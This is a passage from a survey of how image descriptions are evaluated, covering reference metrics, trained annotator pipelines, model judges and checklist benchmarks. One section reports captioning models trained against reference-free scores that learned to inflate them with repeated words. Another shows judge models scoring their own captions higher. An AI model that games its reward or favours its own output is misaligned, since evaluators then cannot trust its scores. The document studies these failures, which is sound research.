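Even with many references, a metric can still be unreliable at ranking two human captions of the same photograph. In the main experiment, which used up to 48 references per photograph, CIDEr scored a caption of the right photograph above a caption of another one 99.7 percent of the time. When both captions were human descriptions of the right photograph, its ranking matched people's judgments 72 percent of the time.

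These tests also can't show whether extra references fix omissions, because participants compared sentences without seeing the picture. By the earlier calculation for omitted words, a set of forty references will almost certainly include a detail that one writer in five mentions. But if only one writer in a hundred mentions it, a set of fifty will still omit it 61 percent of the time.

If only one of 50 references mentions a rare detail, that may not help much either. CIDEr averages over all references, so a model that mentions the detail moves closer to one reference and further from the other 49. BLEU would give full credit for the detail, but also for one worker's mistake. Adding references mainly solves the problem of different wording.

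### Saying what to include and for whom

Vedantam and colleagues told their writers that a good description should help others recognize the image among similar ones, but also asked for descriptions that other people would be likely to write. These instructions can conflict. Many people would write "A cow is standing in a field", but that does little to distinguish the image from others of cows in fields.

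Caption writers for the VizWiz dataset can have a more definite reader in mind, because blind people took its photographs and a writer can consider what the photographer would want to know. But the photographs also differ from COCO's in other ways, so comparing the two sets of captions would not isolate the effect of naming a reader. Captioning the same photographs again with the purpose stated, as Van Miltenburg proposes, would be a fairer test.

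The evidence is better for asking for specific content, which worked in the controlled study by Kamath and colleagues. However, asking for one kind of content mostly did not elicit other kinds. A benchmark builder therefore has to know what is missing before writing the instructions, and an audit is one way to find out.

### Long descriptions by trained annotators

A more ambitious repair is to replace short captions with long descriptions and divide the work among several trained people. In *DOCCI*, Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024) split the task into three stages because writing a long description from scratch tired even expert annotators. Annotators first wrote short notes on the objects and other key aspects of the image, then combined the notes into one text, and finally added details such as colors, textures and how things relate to each other. The descriptions average 136 words, compared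 with 11 for COCO.

One of the researchers and his family took DOCCI's nearly 15,000 photographs, deliberately including groups of similar ones, such as the same cats in different poses. To test whether people could use the descriptions to tell such photographs apart, Onoe and colleagues showed them a description with five similar photographs. People picked the right one 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. This is strong evidence that the descriptions distinguish similar photographs, but weaker evidence that they cover everything in them. The DOCCI description of a yacht omitted the posters in a nearby window, but it could still pass this test easily.

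Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *ImageInWords*, had annotators build on each other's work. They trained a group of more than twenty people for a month, many with backgrounds in fields such as art, photography or creative writing. The procedure had four steps:

1. An object detector marks objects in the image, and a captioning model drafts a description of each.
2. A person deletes, merges or adds objects and corrects their descriptions.
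3. Another draft covers the whole image. A person uses it and the object descriptions to write one long text.
4. Up to two more people correct and extend that text in turn.

After every thousand images, the researchers retrained the captioning model on the finished descriptions to improve the next drafts. The final set covers 9,018 images.

Garg and colleagues measured the gain by writing new descriptions for 100 DOCCI images and having people compare them with the originals. They also compared their descriptions with GPT-4V's on 100 images. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the ImageInWords description was rated better or worse. The rest were rated equal.

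| Quality | Against DOCCI: better / worse | Against GPT-4V: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the key content | 52 / 10 | 48 / 13 |
| Gives specific detail | 87 / 5 | 69 / 16 |
| Avoids hallucination | 47 / 12 | 65 / 6 |

Garg and colleagues report the difference between the two numbers as the improvement, so their 42 percent gain over DOCCI in coverage means 52 minus 10, not that the new descriptions contain 42 percent more of the facts. The hallucination result is the most impressive, because a longer description has more room for error. But GPT-4V is an old model, so we can't infer much about current models from the comparison.

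A person writing one of these descriptions independently needed about 800 seconds, over thirty times as long as the workers who wrote Rashtchian and colleagues' captions. Annotators working in sequence wrote texts about 20 percent longer in 30 percent less time than those working in parallel. Garg and colleagues still found occasional lapses in quality or judgment, along with adjectives that the picture did not support. Annotators without the right vocabulary had difficulty describing images of art.

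The stopping rule also has a weakness. Garg and colleagues reduced the number of rounds once consecutive versions of a description reached a similarity of 0.8, measured as the share of all their word sequences that occur in both. They treat high similarity as a sign of agreement and quality, but a tired annotator who changes nothing also produces a similarity of 1.

### Correcting a model's draft

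The drafts in ImageInWords needed corrections. One described a model bicycle with a basket of pink shells. The first annotator changed the shells to flowers and added that the paint was worn, and the second added that the flowers were artificial and the glass shelf was dusty.

Garg and colleagues had annotators describe 50 images with and without a draft to start from. Raters thought the descriptions that began with a draft covered the key content better in 68 percent of comparisons and worse in 14 percent. On hallucination, they rated those descriptions better in 29 percent and worse in 20 percent, a gap too small to show a difference with so few images. Drafts seem to help people include more than they would when starting from scratch.

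In GroundCap, the model Pixtral wrote the drafts, and people corrected 344 of them. Under the guidelines, they were to keep each draft's structure where possible, add detected objects it had missed, and fix factual errors. The table shows the average ratings before and after correction.

| Quality, from 1 to 5 | Draft | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases linked to the right objects | 3.97 | 4.23 |
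| Detected objects included | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| Accuracy of the description | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| Language | 4.85 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.07 | 4.34 |

The corrections mainly improved the links and barely changed accuracy. The annotators may have missed errors in the text, or the raters may have missed the improvement. Oliveira and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the captions, and its accuracy score rose from 4.11 to 4.34. In the second row, a caption loses no points in either set of ratings for omitting an object that the detector missed.

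Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, relied on models much more heavily. Their 1,038 images include screenshots, charts and crowded scenes, and the reference captions average 770 words. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 each described an image, then compared the descriptions with the image, ranked them and rewrote them, for at most two rounds. The researchers discarded the image unless all three models agreed on the best caption, and people checked only the remaining captions.

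Annotators found mistakes that a quick reader could easily miss. One caption treated the dust behind a racing car as part of the bodywork, and another put a pig outside its pen when it was standing in the doorway. The models invented objects in dark or blurred areas. If annotators couldn't identify something after zooming in, they deleted the mention of it instead of leaving a vague phrase, which favors accuracy over coverage.

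Requiring all three models to agree is a weaker safeguard if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about a given detail 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If half of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a blurred area, it will happen at least 50 times in 1,000. The models also voted on whole captions, so they could agree on the best one even if it contained errors. Discarding images without a unanimous vote probably also removed many of the hardest ones.

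### How drafts influence the people who correct them

Annotators can miss an omission in a draft more easily than a false claim, because nothing in the text draws attention to what is missing. Chun and colleagues use the term "model bias" for a similar problem in caption matching, where people judge only the candidates that models have selected. Garg and colleagues warn that drafts may steer writers toward certain objects or phrases, but their comparison of 50 images measured quality, not this effect.

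Psychologists call the pull of an initial suggestion anchoring. Most experiments that measure it in annotation use simpler tasks than captioning. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. People accepted more wrong values when they had to correct any value they rejected. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favored it.

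That task had a clear right answer and a single number to check. Correcting one claim in a 770-word caption means finding it, inspecting the image and rewriting a sentence, so people are probably more tempted to leave the error in.

The closest parallel for benchmarks is a study of grammatical annotation, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), in which people either corrected a parser's analysis of a sentence or wrote their own from scratch. The corrected analyses were worse, but the ones written from scratch had also gone through a round of review, which may explain part of the difference. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions for subjective labels.

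Not every study finds that people accept wrong suggestions so easily. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many wrong labels suggested for tweets. Many of the errors were obvious to a person, such as labeling a tweet about a model in a protective suit as a comment on pandemic measures. People seem to resist plainly wrong suggestions, but the errors left in a strong model's draft are mostly plausible.

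If drafts shape the final references, models from the same family as the drafter may get an unfair advantage. The PerceptionRubrics results don't settle whether this happens. Models are scored on checklists that Gemini 3 Pro derived from the captions. Seed and Gemini models take the top four places, with scores from 68.8 to 70.1 percent. The best model from a family that wrote no drafts, Qwen3.6-Plus, scores 62.3. But GPT-5.4 scores only 60.8 although GPT-5.2 helped write the drafts, and Seed-1.8, which also wrote drafts, scores 54.3. The leading models may just be better at describing images.

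Wei and colleagues' ranking put five models in the same order as human votes on a public leaderboard did. None of the five was a Seed or Gemini model, so this comparison can't show whether the benchmark favors those families.

References made by correcting a model's draft descriptions may favor that model. To test this directly, researchers could have two groups of annotators correct drafts for the same images, with each group using a different model's drafts, then score both models against both sets of references. If each model scores higher against the references made from its own drafts, the difference measures the advantage. Researchers could also plant known errors and omissions in some drafts and count how many the annotators fix.

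## Judging a description directly against the image

Even carefully corrected references leave things out, and some may favor the model that drafted them. A reference-free metric avoids both problems by comparing the description with the image, as a human rater does. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first widely adopted metric of this kind.

### How CLIPScore works

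CLIPScore uses CLIP, the retrieval model that served as a reader in the tests of discriminating descriptions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each produces a list of 512 numbers. CLIP's developers trained both networks on image-caption pairs from the web, so that the two lists have a high cosine similarity when an image and a caption belong together and a low one when they don't. Scoring takes three steps:

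1. The image network turns the image into a vector v.
2. The text network turns the caption, with "A photo depicts" added in front, into a vector c.
3. A program computes the cosine of the two vectors and rescales it.

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 spreads them from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. If references are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of this score and the caption's highest cosine with any reference.

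On the Flickr8k expert ratings, CLIPScore's correlation with human judgments (multiplied by 100) was 51.2, compared with 44.9 for SPICE, the best of the five common metrics. RefCLIPScore's was 53.0. But in the survey by Berger and colleagues, MPNetScore, which never uses the image, scored 54.7. CLIPScore's advantage over the older metrics therefore doesn't show that references were the main problem.

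Hessel and colleagues also tested correct COCO captions against copies with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore, which compares a caption with the image, scored the correct caption higher 87.2 percent of the time. CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written references, did so 82.5 percent of the time with one reference and 90.6 percent with four, so it was better than CLIPScore at detecting wrong nouns when it had four references.

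Results outside everyday photographs depended on whether good references existed. For alt-text on Twitter, where the only "reference" was the text of the tweet, CLIPScore correlated with expert ratings at 48.4 and BERTScore at 15. For news photographs, METEOR matched the raters' choice between two captions 93 percent of the time and CLIPScore 65 percent. One published caption said a room was in a home on a charity's tour, which nobody could tell from the picture. However, the raters had to choose the caption closer to the published one, which favors metrics like METEOR that make the same comparison.

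### Descriptions too long for CLIP

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many DOCCI descriptions are longer than that, so CLIPScore ignores the text past the limit. The useful limit is even lower, because CLIP learned from short web captions. In an experiment in *Long-CLIP* (2024), lengthening the captions beyond about 20 tokens hardly improved CLIP's R@1.

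Long-CLIP is a modified CLIP that accepts 248 tokens. It keeps CLIP's first 20 text positions, stretches the other 57 by a factor of four, and is trained on long captions. *β-CLIP* (2025) calls this a partial solution and cites evidence that training on long captions makes retrieval worse for short ones.

Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, tested metrics on errors late in a description. They had GPT-4o write false versions of long human descriptions from DOCCI and ImageInWords, for example with a wrong count or position. Every change came after the 77th token, where CLIPScore cuts off the text. CLIPScore never scored the true version higher. The two versions were identical up to the cutoff, so they must have received the same score, and ties apparently counted as failures. The Long-CLIP versions of the metric scored the true version higher 67 to 69 percent of the time.

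### Testing metrics against human votes

Cheng and colleagues used the votes from CapArena, their blind comparison of long descriptions, to test metrics in two ways. Caption-level agreement is the share of pairs on which the metric's result matches the human vote (first description better, second better, or a tie). To measure model-level agreement, they replaced every human vote with the metric's result, ranked the 14 models again and computed the rank correlation with the human ranking.

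The last column below shows how many of the 91 model pairs each metric put in the wrong order, calculated from the Kendall's tau values that Cheng and colleagues report. The judges received instructions similar to the annotators' guidelines.

| Metric | Uses the image | Uses a human reference | Caption-level agreement | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
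| Longer description wins | no | no | 0.585 | 0.710 | 19 |
| BLEU (four-word) | no | yes | 0.474 | 0.424 | 31 |
| CIDEr | no | yes | 0.384 | −0.279 | 55 |
| METEOR | no | yes | 0.576 | 0.785 | 19 |
| CLIPScore | yes | no | 0.325 | −0.574 | 66 |
| CLIPScore with Long-CLIP | yes | no | 0.400 | −0.226 | 51 |
| FLEUR, an older model judge | yes | no | 0.458 | 0.393 | 32 |
| GPT-4o as judge | yes | no | 0.628 | 0.930 | 9 |
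| GPT-4o as judge, with reference | yes | yes | 0.627 | 0.943 | 7 |

Two metrics can have the same caption-level agreement with people and still rank models differently. Suppose people prefer model A's description to model B's in 60 of 100 pairs. One metric reverses 10 of A's wins and 10 of B's, so it matches their preferences on 80 pairs and gives A 60 wins. Another metric reverses 20 of A's wins, so it also matches on 80 pairs, but it gives A 40 wins and ranks B first.

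METEOR agrees with human voters on individual pairs of descriptions nearly as often as GPT-4o does, but it ranks twice as many pairs of models in the wrong order. Cheng and colleagues compared each model's average win rate under a metric with its win rate in the human votes. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o.

Choosing the longer description does fairly well because the annotators rewarded coverage, but it always overrates models that are wordy without being better. METEOR may have the same weakness, since it gives extra weight to covering the reference's words. GPT-4o doesn't just follow length. In an automatic benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built around it, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Qwen wrote 164 words per image and Gemini wrote 417.

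CLIPScore put only 25 pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would have given better results. Its caption-level agreement was lowest, at 27 percent, on the pairs that people found easiest. CLIP probably works better on short, plain texts and penalizes the longer descriptions that people preferred. Removing the reference therefore doesn't help if the replacement can't process the text. GPT-4o can process both a long description and the image, and it beats every metric in the table that relies on a reference alone.

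Adding a DOCCI reference to GPT-4o's prompt corrected the order of two more pairs of models but didn't change caption-level agreement, which is weak evidence that references help. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) has stronger evidence from video. Without references, G-VEval, another judge based on GPT-4o, had a correlation of 55.8 with human ratings of the factual accuracy of cooking-video captions. Adding references raised it to 72.4. Even a reference that omits a lot can help, because the judge can check the missing details against the image or video.

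GPT-4o is still less reliable than people at comparing closely matched models. For the most evenly matched models, it agreed with the annotators on 56 percent of pairs, with or without the reference, while the annotators agreed with each other on 62 percent.

### When models learn to raise the score

Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for training captioning models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this approach with five reference-free metrics in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them.

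The researchers first trained a captioning model to imitate COCO captions. They then applied the reinforcement learning method used in CIDEr training, but with a reference-free score as the reward. The table shows each metric's own score before and after this second stage, and the CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) of the resulting captions. CIDEr was 110.5 before the second stage.

| Metric used as reward | Its own score | CIDEr afterward |
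|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 → 74.0 | 35.0 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 → 77.2 | 52.6 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 → 47.0 | 68.4 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 → 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InfoMetIC+ | 10.9 → 15.2 | 38.2 |

A lower CIDEr score doesn't prove that captions got worse, since training for discrimination also lowered ClipCap's CIDEr score but made its captions more useful to people. Here, though, the captions were plainly worse. The original model wrote "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball", but after training on CLIPScore, its caption for the same picture ended "on a rug with a white ball and white ball". The scores that Ma and colleagues report imply that each of the five rewards lowered GPT-4V's rating of the captions' coherence, relevance and fluency by 14 to 23 points out of 100.

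These metrics reward repetition because they respond mainly to which words occur and much less to how they fit together. *InfoMetIC* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the same weakness, although it adds one score for how well the words fit the image and another for how much of the image the caption mentions. ClipCap's reward may have been safer because it compared the target with 99 other images, so a phrase that raised the score for all of them equally gained nothing.

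Ma and colleagues then retrained CLIP to score the bad captions below human ones. To test the repaired metric, they gave it ten captions for each of 5,000 images, five written by people and five with such flaws. It scored a human caption highest for 96.6 percent of images, compared with 55.2 percent for the original CLIPScore and 50 percent by chance. GPT-4V also rated a captioning model higher after reinforcement learning with the repaired metric than before it. The repair therefore held up for one round of training, although another round might expose a different weakness.

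Human ratings of ordinary captions would not have revealed the problem. On the Flickr8k expert ratings, the repaired metric had a correlation of 56.3, and a version of CLIPScore retrained on human captions alone did slightly better, at 57.4. But a captioning model trained on that version repeated "wooden" about ten times in a row when describing a cutting board.

### Judges that favor certain models

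Repeated words are less likely to mislead a large model used as a judge, but it can favor captions from particular models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, with and without human references, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

A model might give its own captions high scores because they are good, so the researchers adjusted the average scores in two steps. They first rescaled each judge's averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in generosity. They then rescaled the 12 scores for each captioning model the same way, which removes differences in caption quality as the judges collectively see it. A positive adjusted score for a model's own captions means it rated them higher than the judges did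 on average.

All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without references. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 12 positive signs would occur once in 4,096 tries. Without references, the score was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL was almost alone in rating its own captions so highly. But the score measures how far a judge stands apart from the others, not how many points it adds, so even a small difference can produce a high score if the other 11 judges agree closely.

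In one example, Gemini described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave the caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

Related models also tended to favor each other's captions. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favored two successors that reuse parts of its training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, but outsiders can't tell whether they share training data.

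Judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with text answers, not captions, by pairing an answer with a padded version of it. On a scale where positive scores favor the longer version, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' tendency to overvalue informative answers to their reliance on text over the picture. A judge with this tendency would reward a detailed caption without checking its details against the image.

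### BEiTScore and Rigel

Two metrics from 2026 are designed to match large judges with much smaller models. BEiTScore's larger version has 675 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as EXPERT, a model judge fine-tuned to score captions. BEiTScore processes image and text together, so it can relate words to parts of the image, whereas CLIP processes them separately and compares only the final vectors.

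Gomes and colleagues first trained their model to tell true captions from false ones. Some false captions had a changed object, number or position. Others had repeated or shuffled words, which targets the weakness found in the Cobra study. They then trained the model to predict human ratings.

Rigel changes how a language model produces a score. Judges such as G-VEval use the probabilities that the model assigns to the digits of the score, but the model also spreads probability over about 100,000 other tokens. Koyama and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with one that has only five outputs, for ratings from 1 to 5. They first trained this layer to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the five digits, then kept it fixed while they trained the rest of the model on human ratings. The final score is the average rating weighted by probability. If the model assigns probabilities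 of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the average is 4.3, which becomes 0.825 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Nebula is a collection of about 33,000 rated captions.

| Metric | Human references | Flickr8k expert ratings | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | yes | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| CLIPScore | no | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| EXPERT | no | 56.7 | 54.9 |
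| G-VEval with GPT-4o | no | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| Rigel | no | 59.9 | 55.1 |
| Rigel | yes | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| BEiTScore (large) | no | 60.2 | 56.7 |

BEiTScore has an advantage on Nebula because it was trained on other ratings from that collection. References helped Rigel on Nebula and hurt it slightly on Flickr8k. Rigel's largest improvement was on video. On one set of factual accuracy ratings, it reached a correlation of 63.6 without references, compared with 48.8 for G-VEval.

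Neither metric handles word order and relations reliably. Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, for instance to swap who does what. BEiTScore matched all the images and captions correctly in 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for the larger CLIPScore, 16.7 percent by chance and 85.5 percent for people.

### The circularity objection

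Researchers trust model judges because their scores agree with human ratings. One objection is that this reasoning is circular, because raters miss plausible errors, such as a wrong time on a clock, and a judge that misses the same errors will appear perfectly accurate. A judge may also be prone to the same mistakes as the model it grades, and so accept them. This would be much like grading a model against a reference whose errors it has learned to repeat.

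BEiTScore gives good evidence that judges can differ greatly even when they correlate almost equally well with human ratings. Gomes and colleagues trained a version of their model without the first stage, which teaches it to recognize false captions. Its correlation on Nebula was 56.3, against 56.7 for the full model. On the long descriptions with late errors, it chose the true description 73.7 percent of the time, against 90.7 percent for the full model.

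The same test suggests one reply, which is to validate judges on planted errors, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on whether a rater noticed anything. Some judges do quite well by this standard. EXPERT chose the true long description 94.3 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, which had written the errors, chose it only 80.8 percent of the time. When the error was in the text of a sign or label, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 62.3 percent. It may not be especially bad at spotting errors it wrote itself, since it also scored only 66.7 percent on SugarCrepe, an older test with short captions. Newer judges probably do better, but planted errors may still differ from the ones that models make naturally.

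Another way to reduce favoritism is to use several judges from different model families. Koyama and colleagues combined five models into a panel whose average preference for its own captions was 0.15, far below GPT-4o's 1.08. Its correlation with human ratings rose slightly on Nebula, from 56.1 to 56.4, and fell on Flickr8k, from 61.5 to 59.0. A panel is therefore a good defense against favoritism, but the researchers measured favoritism by comparing models with each other. If all 12 models had accepted the imaginary beekeeper, the measure would have shown no bias.

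Shared errors of this kind occur. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, a caption gave "crepes" on a sign as "cremes" and left out the background. People gave it an average of 0.42 out of 1, while Rigel gave it 0.78 and G-VEval and FLEUR both gave it 0.83. The raters noticed the problem here, but a rare kind of error has little effect on a correlation over thousands of captions.

Shared errors may not matter for ranking models if they help every model equally. GPT-4o ranked models well as a judge in CapArena, which gives this some support. But GPT-4o was also one of the models being judged, and human voters had ranked it first, so favoring itself could not have lowered the rank correlation. Favoritism matters most between evenly matched models, where GPT-4o agreed least with people.

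Human references give a judge information from outside the models, but they don't reliably reduce favoritism. With references, GPT-4o's preference for its own captions fell from 1.08 to 0.55, while Gemini's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. References may be more useful against shared perception errors. A judge could catch "cremes" by comparing it with a reference that spells the word correctly, but only if the person who wrote the reference chose to mention the sign.

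## Checklists, questions and reconstruction as tests of a description

A benchmark builder who wants the text on a sign to count can test for it directly. The builder lists many small facts about the picture and checks the description for each one, instead of grading its similarity to one human sentence. A related approach gives a second model the description but not the picture, then tests whether that model can answer questions about the picture or redraw it. Both approaches accept any wording and usually don't penalize true details that nobody thought to list.

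### One caption and ten facts

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle outside a bakery. A model writes: "A green bicycle with a basket of flowers leans against a brick wall, and a black cat sits beside it. The front tire is flat." The tire is flat, but the photograph's checklist doesn't include that detail.

| Fact on the list | In the caption |
|---|---|
| There is a bicycle | right |
| The bicycle is green | right |
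| It leans against a wall | right |
| The wall is brick | right |
| The bicycle has a basket | right |
| The basket holds bread | wrong |
| A cat sits beside the bicycle | right |
| The cat is gray | wrong |
| A sign reads "No parking" | missing |
| The ground is wet | missing |

The caption gets six of the ten facts right, so its coverage of the list is 60 percent. The caption makes nine claims of its own, and seven are true, including the one about the flat tire, so its accuracy is 78 percent. A grader with only the list would calculate an accuracy of 6/9, or 67 percent, because they couldn't confirm the flat tire.

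### Details that should and should not appear

Lian and colleagues found that the judge in VideoRefer-Bench treated true details as invented, and they built DLC-Bench to avoid this. The model being tested describes one marked object in a photograph. A text-only language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answers multiple-choice questions about the description. The benchmark has 892 questions about some 100 objects.

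Positive questions cover details that the description should include. A correct detail earns one point, a partly correct one earns half a point, a missing one earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. With the ten facts as positive questions, the bicycle caption would score (6 − 2)/10, or 40 percent. Negative questions cover details that the description should leave out, such as a part that this object lacks or something else in the photograph. The description earns a point for omitting the detail and loses one for including it. It earns no points on either kind of question unless it identifies the object correctly, so a baseline that gives the same description every time would do badly.

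In one example, the object is a stove with coil burners. The sample description earns a point on a positive question for putting the control panel at the back, and a point on a negative question for not mentioning an induction cooktop. It also calls the cooktop smooth and flat, which sounds more like glass than coils, but neither of those questions covers this.

Lian and colleagues' model DAM scored 52.3 percent on positive questions and 82.2 percent on negative ones, compared with 43.4 and 79.6 for GPT-4o. The average of the two scores can be misleading, because a model that named every object correctly and wrote nothing else would get about 0 on the positive questions and 100 on the negative ones. Its average of 50 would beat seven of the ten general-purpose models in the comparison.

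### Facts that a caption must get right

A plain average can hide a serious error, such as a wrong digit in a financial table. Wei and colleagues therefore divide the checklists in PerceptionRubrics into two parts. Each image has on average 3.9 "Must-Right" items for the essential facts and 6.4 "Easy-Wrong" items for details that models often get wrong. A text-only judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each item as passed or failed. The score is

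S = G × (Easy-Wrong items passed / all Easy-Wrong items)

where G is 1 if the caption passes every Must-Right item and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the essential facts in the bicycle photograph are the bicycle, the wall it leans against, the basket and the cat. The caption gets all four right. It also gets two of the other six facts right, which gives it a score of 33 percent. If the sign replaces the basket as an essential fact, the same caption scores 0 because it fails on the sign.

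GPT-4o scored only 12.6 percent on the benchmark, where the best models reach about 70 percent. Wei and colleagues stress what they call a reliability gap, meaning that models pass most Must-Right items but often fail at least one per image. For example, Qwen3-VL-235B passed 88.6 percent of the items, but passed all of them for only 64.2 percent of images. Most of this gap arises simply because a model has to pass several items at once. A model with an 88.6 percent chance on each of four independent items would pass all four 62 percent of the time (0.886⁴). The gap therefore doesn't show that models find it especially hard to get several facts right together.

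The evidence that PerceptionRubrics agrees with people is limited. PerceptionRubrics and human voters ranked five models in the same order, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Two random rankings of five models would match 1 time in 120. But the votes come from Vision Arena, where people judge conversations about images, not specifically captions, and GPT-4o's very low score probably accounts for much of the correlation.

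Two other checks were somewhat reassuring. Caption length correlated only weakly with the score for both models tested (−0.08 and 0.17). Using GPT-5.5 as the judge raised scores by about six points but did not change the ranking of three models.

### Training on coverage and accuracy

*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores coverage and accuracy separately, calling them completeness and correctness. Nobody can list every fact in a picture, so both scores are approximations. For completeness, four models write questions about each image, about ten on average, and a judge tries to answer them from the caption alone. For correctness, a program splits the caption into claims, and a judge that sees the picture rates each claim from 0 to 1. If neither judge made mistakes, the bicycle caption would score 6/10 for completeness and 7/9 for correctness.

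Tang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to raise a weighted sum of the two scores. The correctness score got 95 percent of the weight, apparently because hallucinations are rare and this score varies little between captions. The table shows results on a set of charts and a set of images containing text. "Answered" is the percentage of questions that a judge answered correctly from the captions, and "true" is the correctness score.

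| Training reward | Charts: answered | Charts: true | Text: answered | Text: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training for correctness alone made the captions of text much less useful, probably because a model can avoid errors by leaving the text out. Training for completeness alone was less clearly harmful, since correctness fell slightly on text but rose on charts. Correctness also fell slightly in CapRL, an earlier model that other researchers trained only to make questions answerable. It scored 66.9 on correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from, while the average share of questions answered from its captions rose from 45.8 to 51.1 percent.

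Across nine test sets, training on both rewards raised the share of answered questions from 50.1 to 52.8 percent, but correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6. The correctness judge during training was also Qwen3-VL-2B, so it may have made the same mistakes as the captioning model. It also checked at most five claims per caption.

### Answering questions without the picture

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a caption can replace its image. The benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers from the caption or chooses "Cannot answer from the caption." A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "Cannot answer" scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of other options.

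With four options, declining to answer scores 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 average for random guessing. The bicycle caption would score (6 + 2 × 0.30)/10, or 66 percent. A caption with no useful information could score about 30 percent, so scores in the 50s for very short captions are less impressive than they look.

GPT-5 answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly when it saw the images, and accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when the questions were answered from its captions. The 98 percent is largely a result of how the benchmark was made, because GPT-5 helped write the questions and was one of the two models that checked them. Most questions were included only because both checkers gave the intended answer.

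A more convincing comparison is between two models that did neither job, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They scored only 1.1 points apart when they saw the images, but their captions scored 17.2 points apart. A model's ability to answer a question about an image is therefore a poor guide to whether its caption will mention the answer.

Yang and colleagues also varied the instructions. Scores rose by about 34 points when the models went from very short captions, averaging 21 words, to ordinary detailed ones of 317 words, but going to 471 words added less than half a point. Giving the models a list of aspects to describe lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories, because the models often filled it in like a form. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, people included more of what the instructions asked for.

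Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, ask more questions per image, 74 on average, and separate wrong answers from unanswered questions:

overall accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on attempted questions

For the bicycle caption, this is 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/10. The table shows five of the 13 tested models, with length in tokens and the other figures in percent.

| Captioning model | Length | Attempted | Correct when attempted | Overall |
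|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7 | 93.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3 | 93.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5 | 93.9 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 |

The models differ by about one point in the fourth column, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how much their captions include. All of them received the same short request to describe the image in detail, and some may be able to recognize more in the image than their captions mention.

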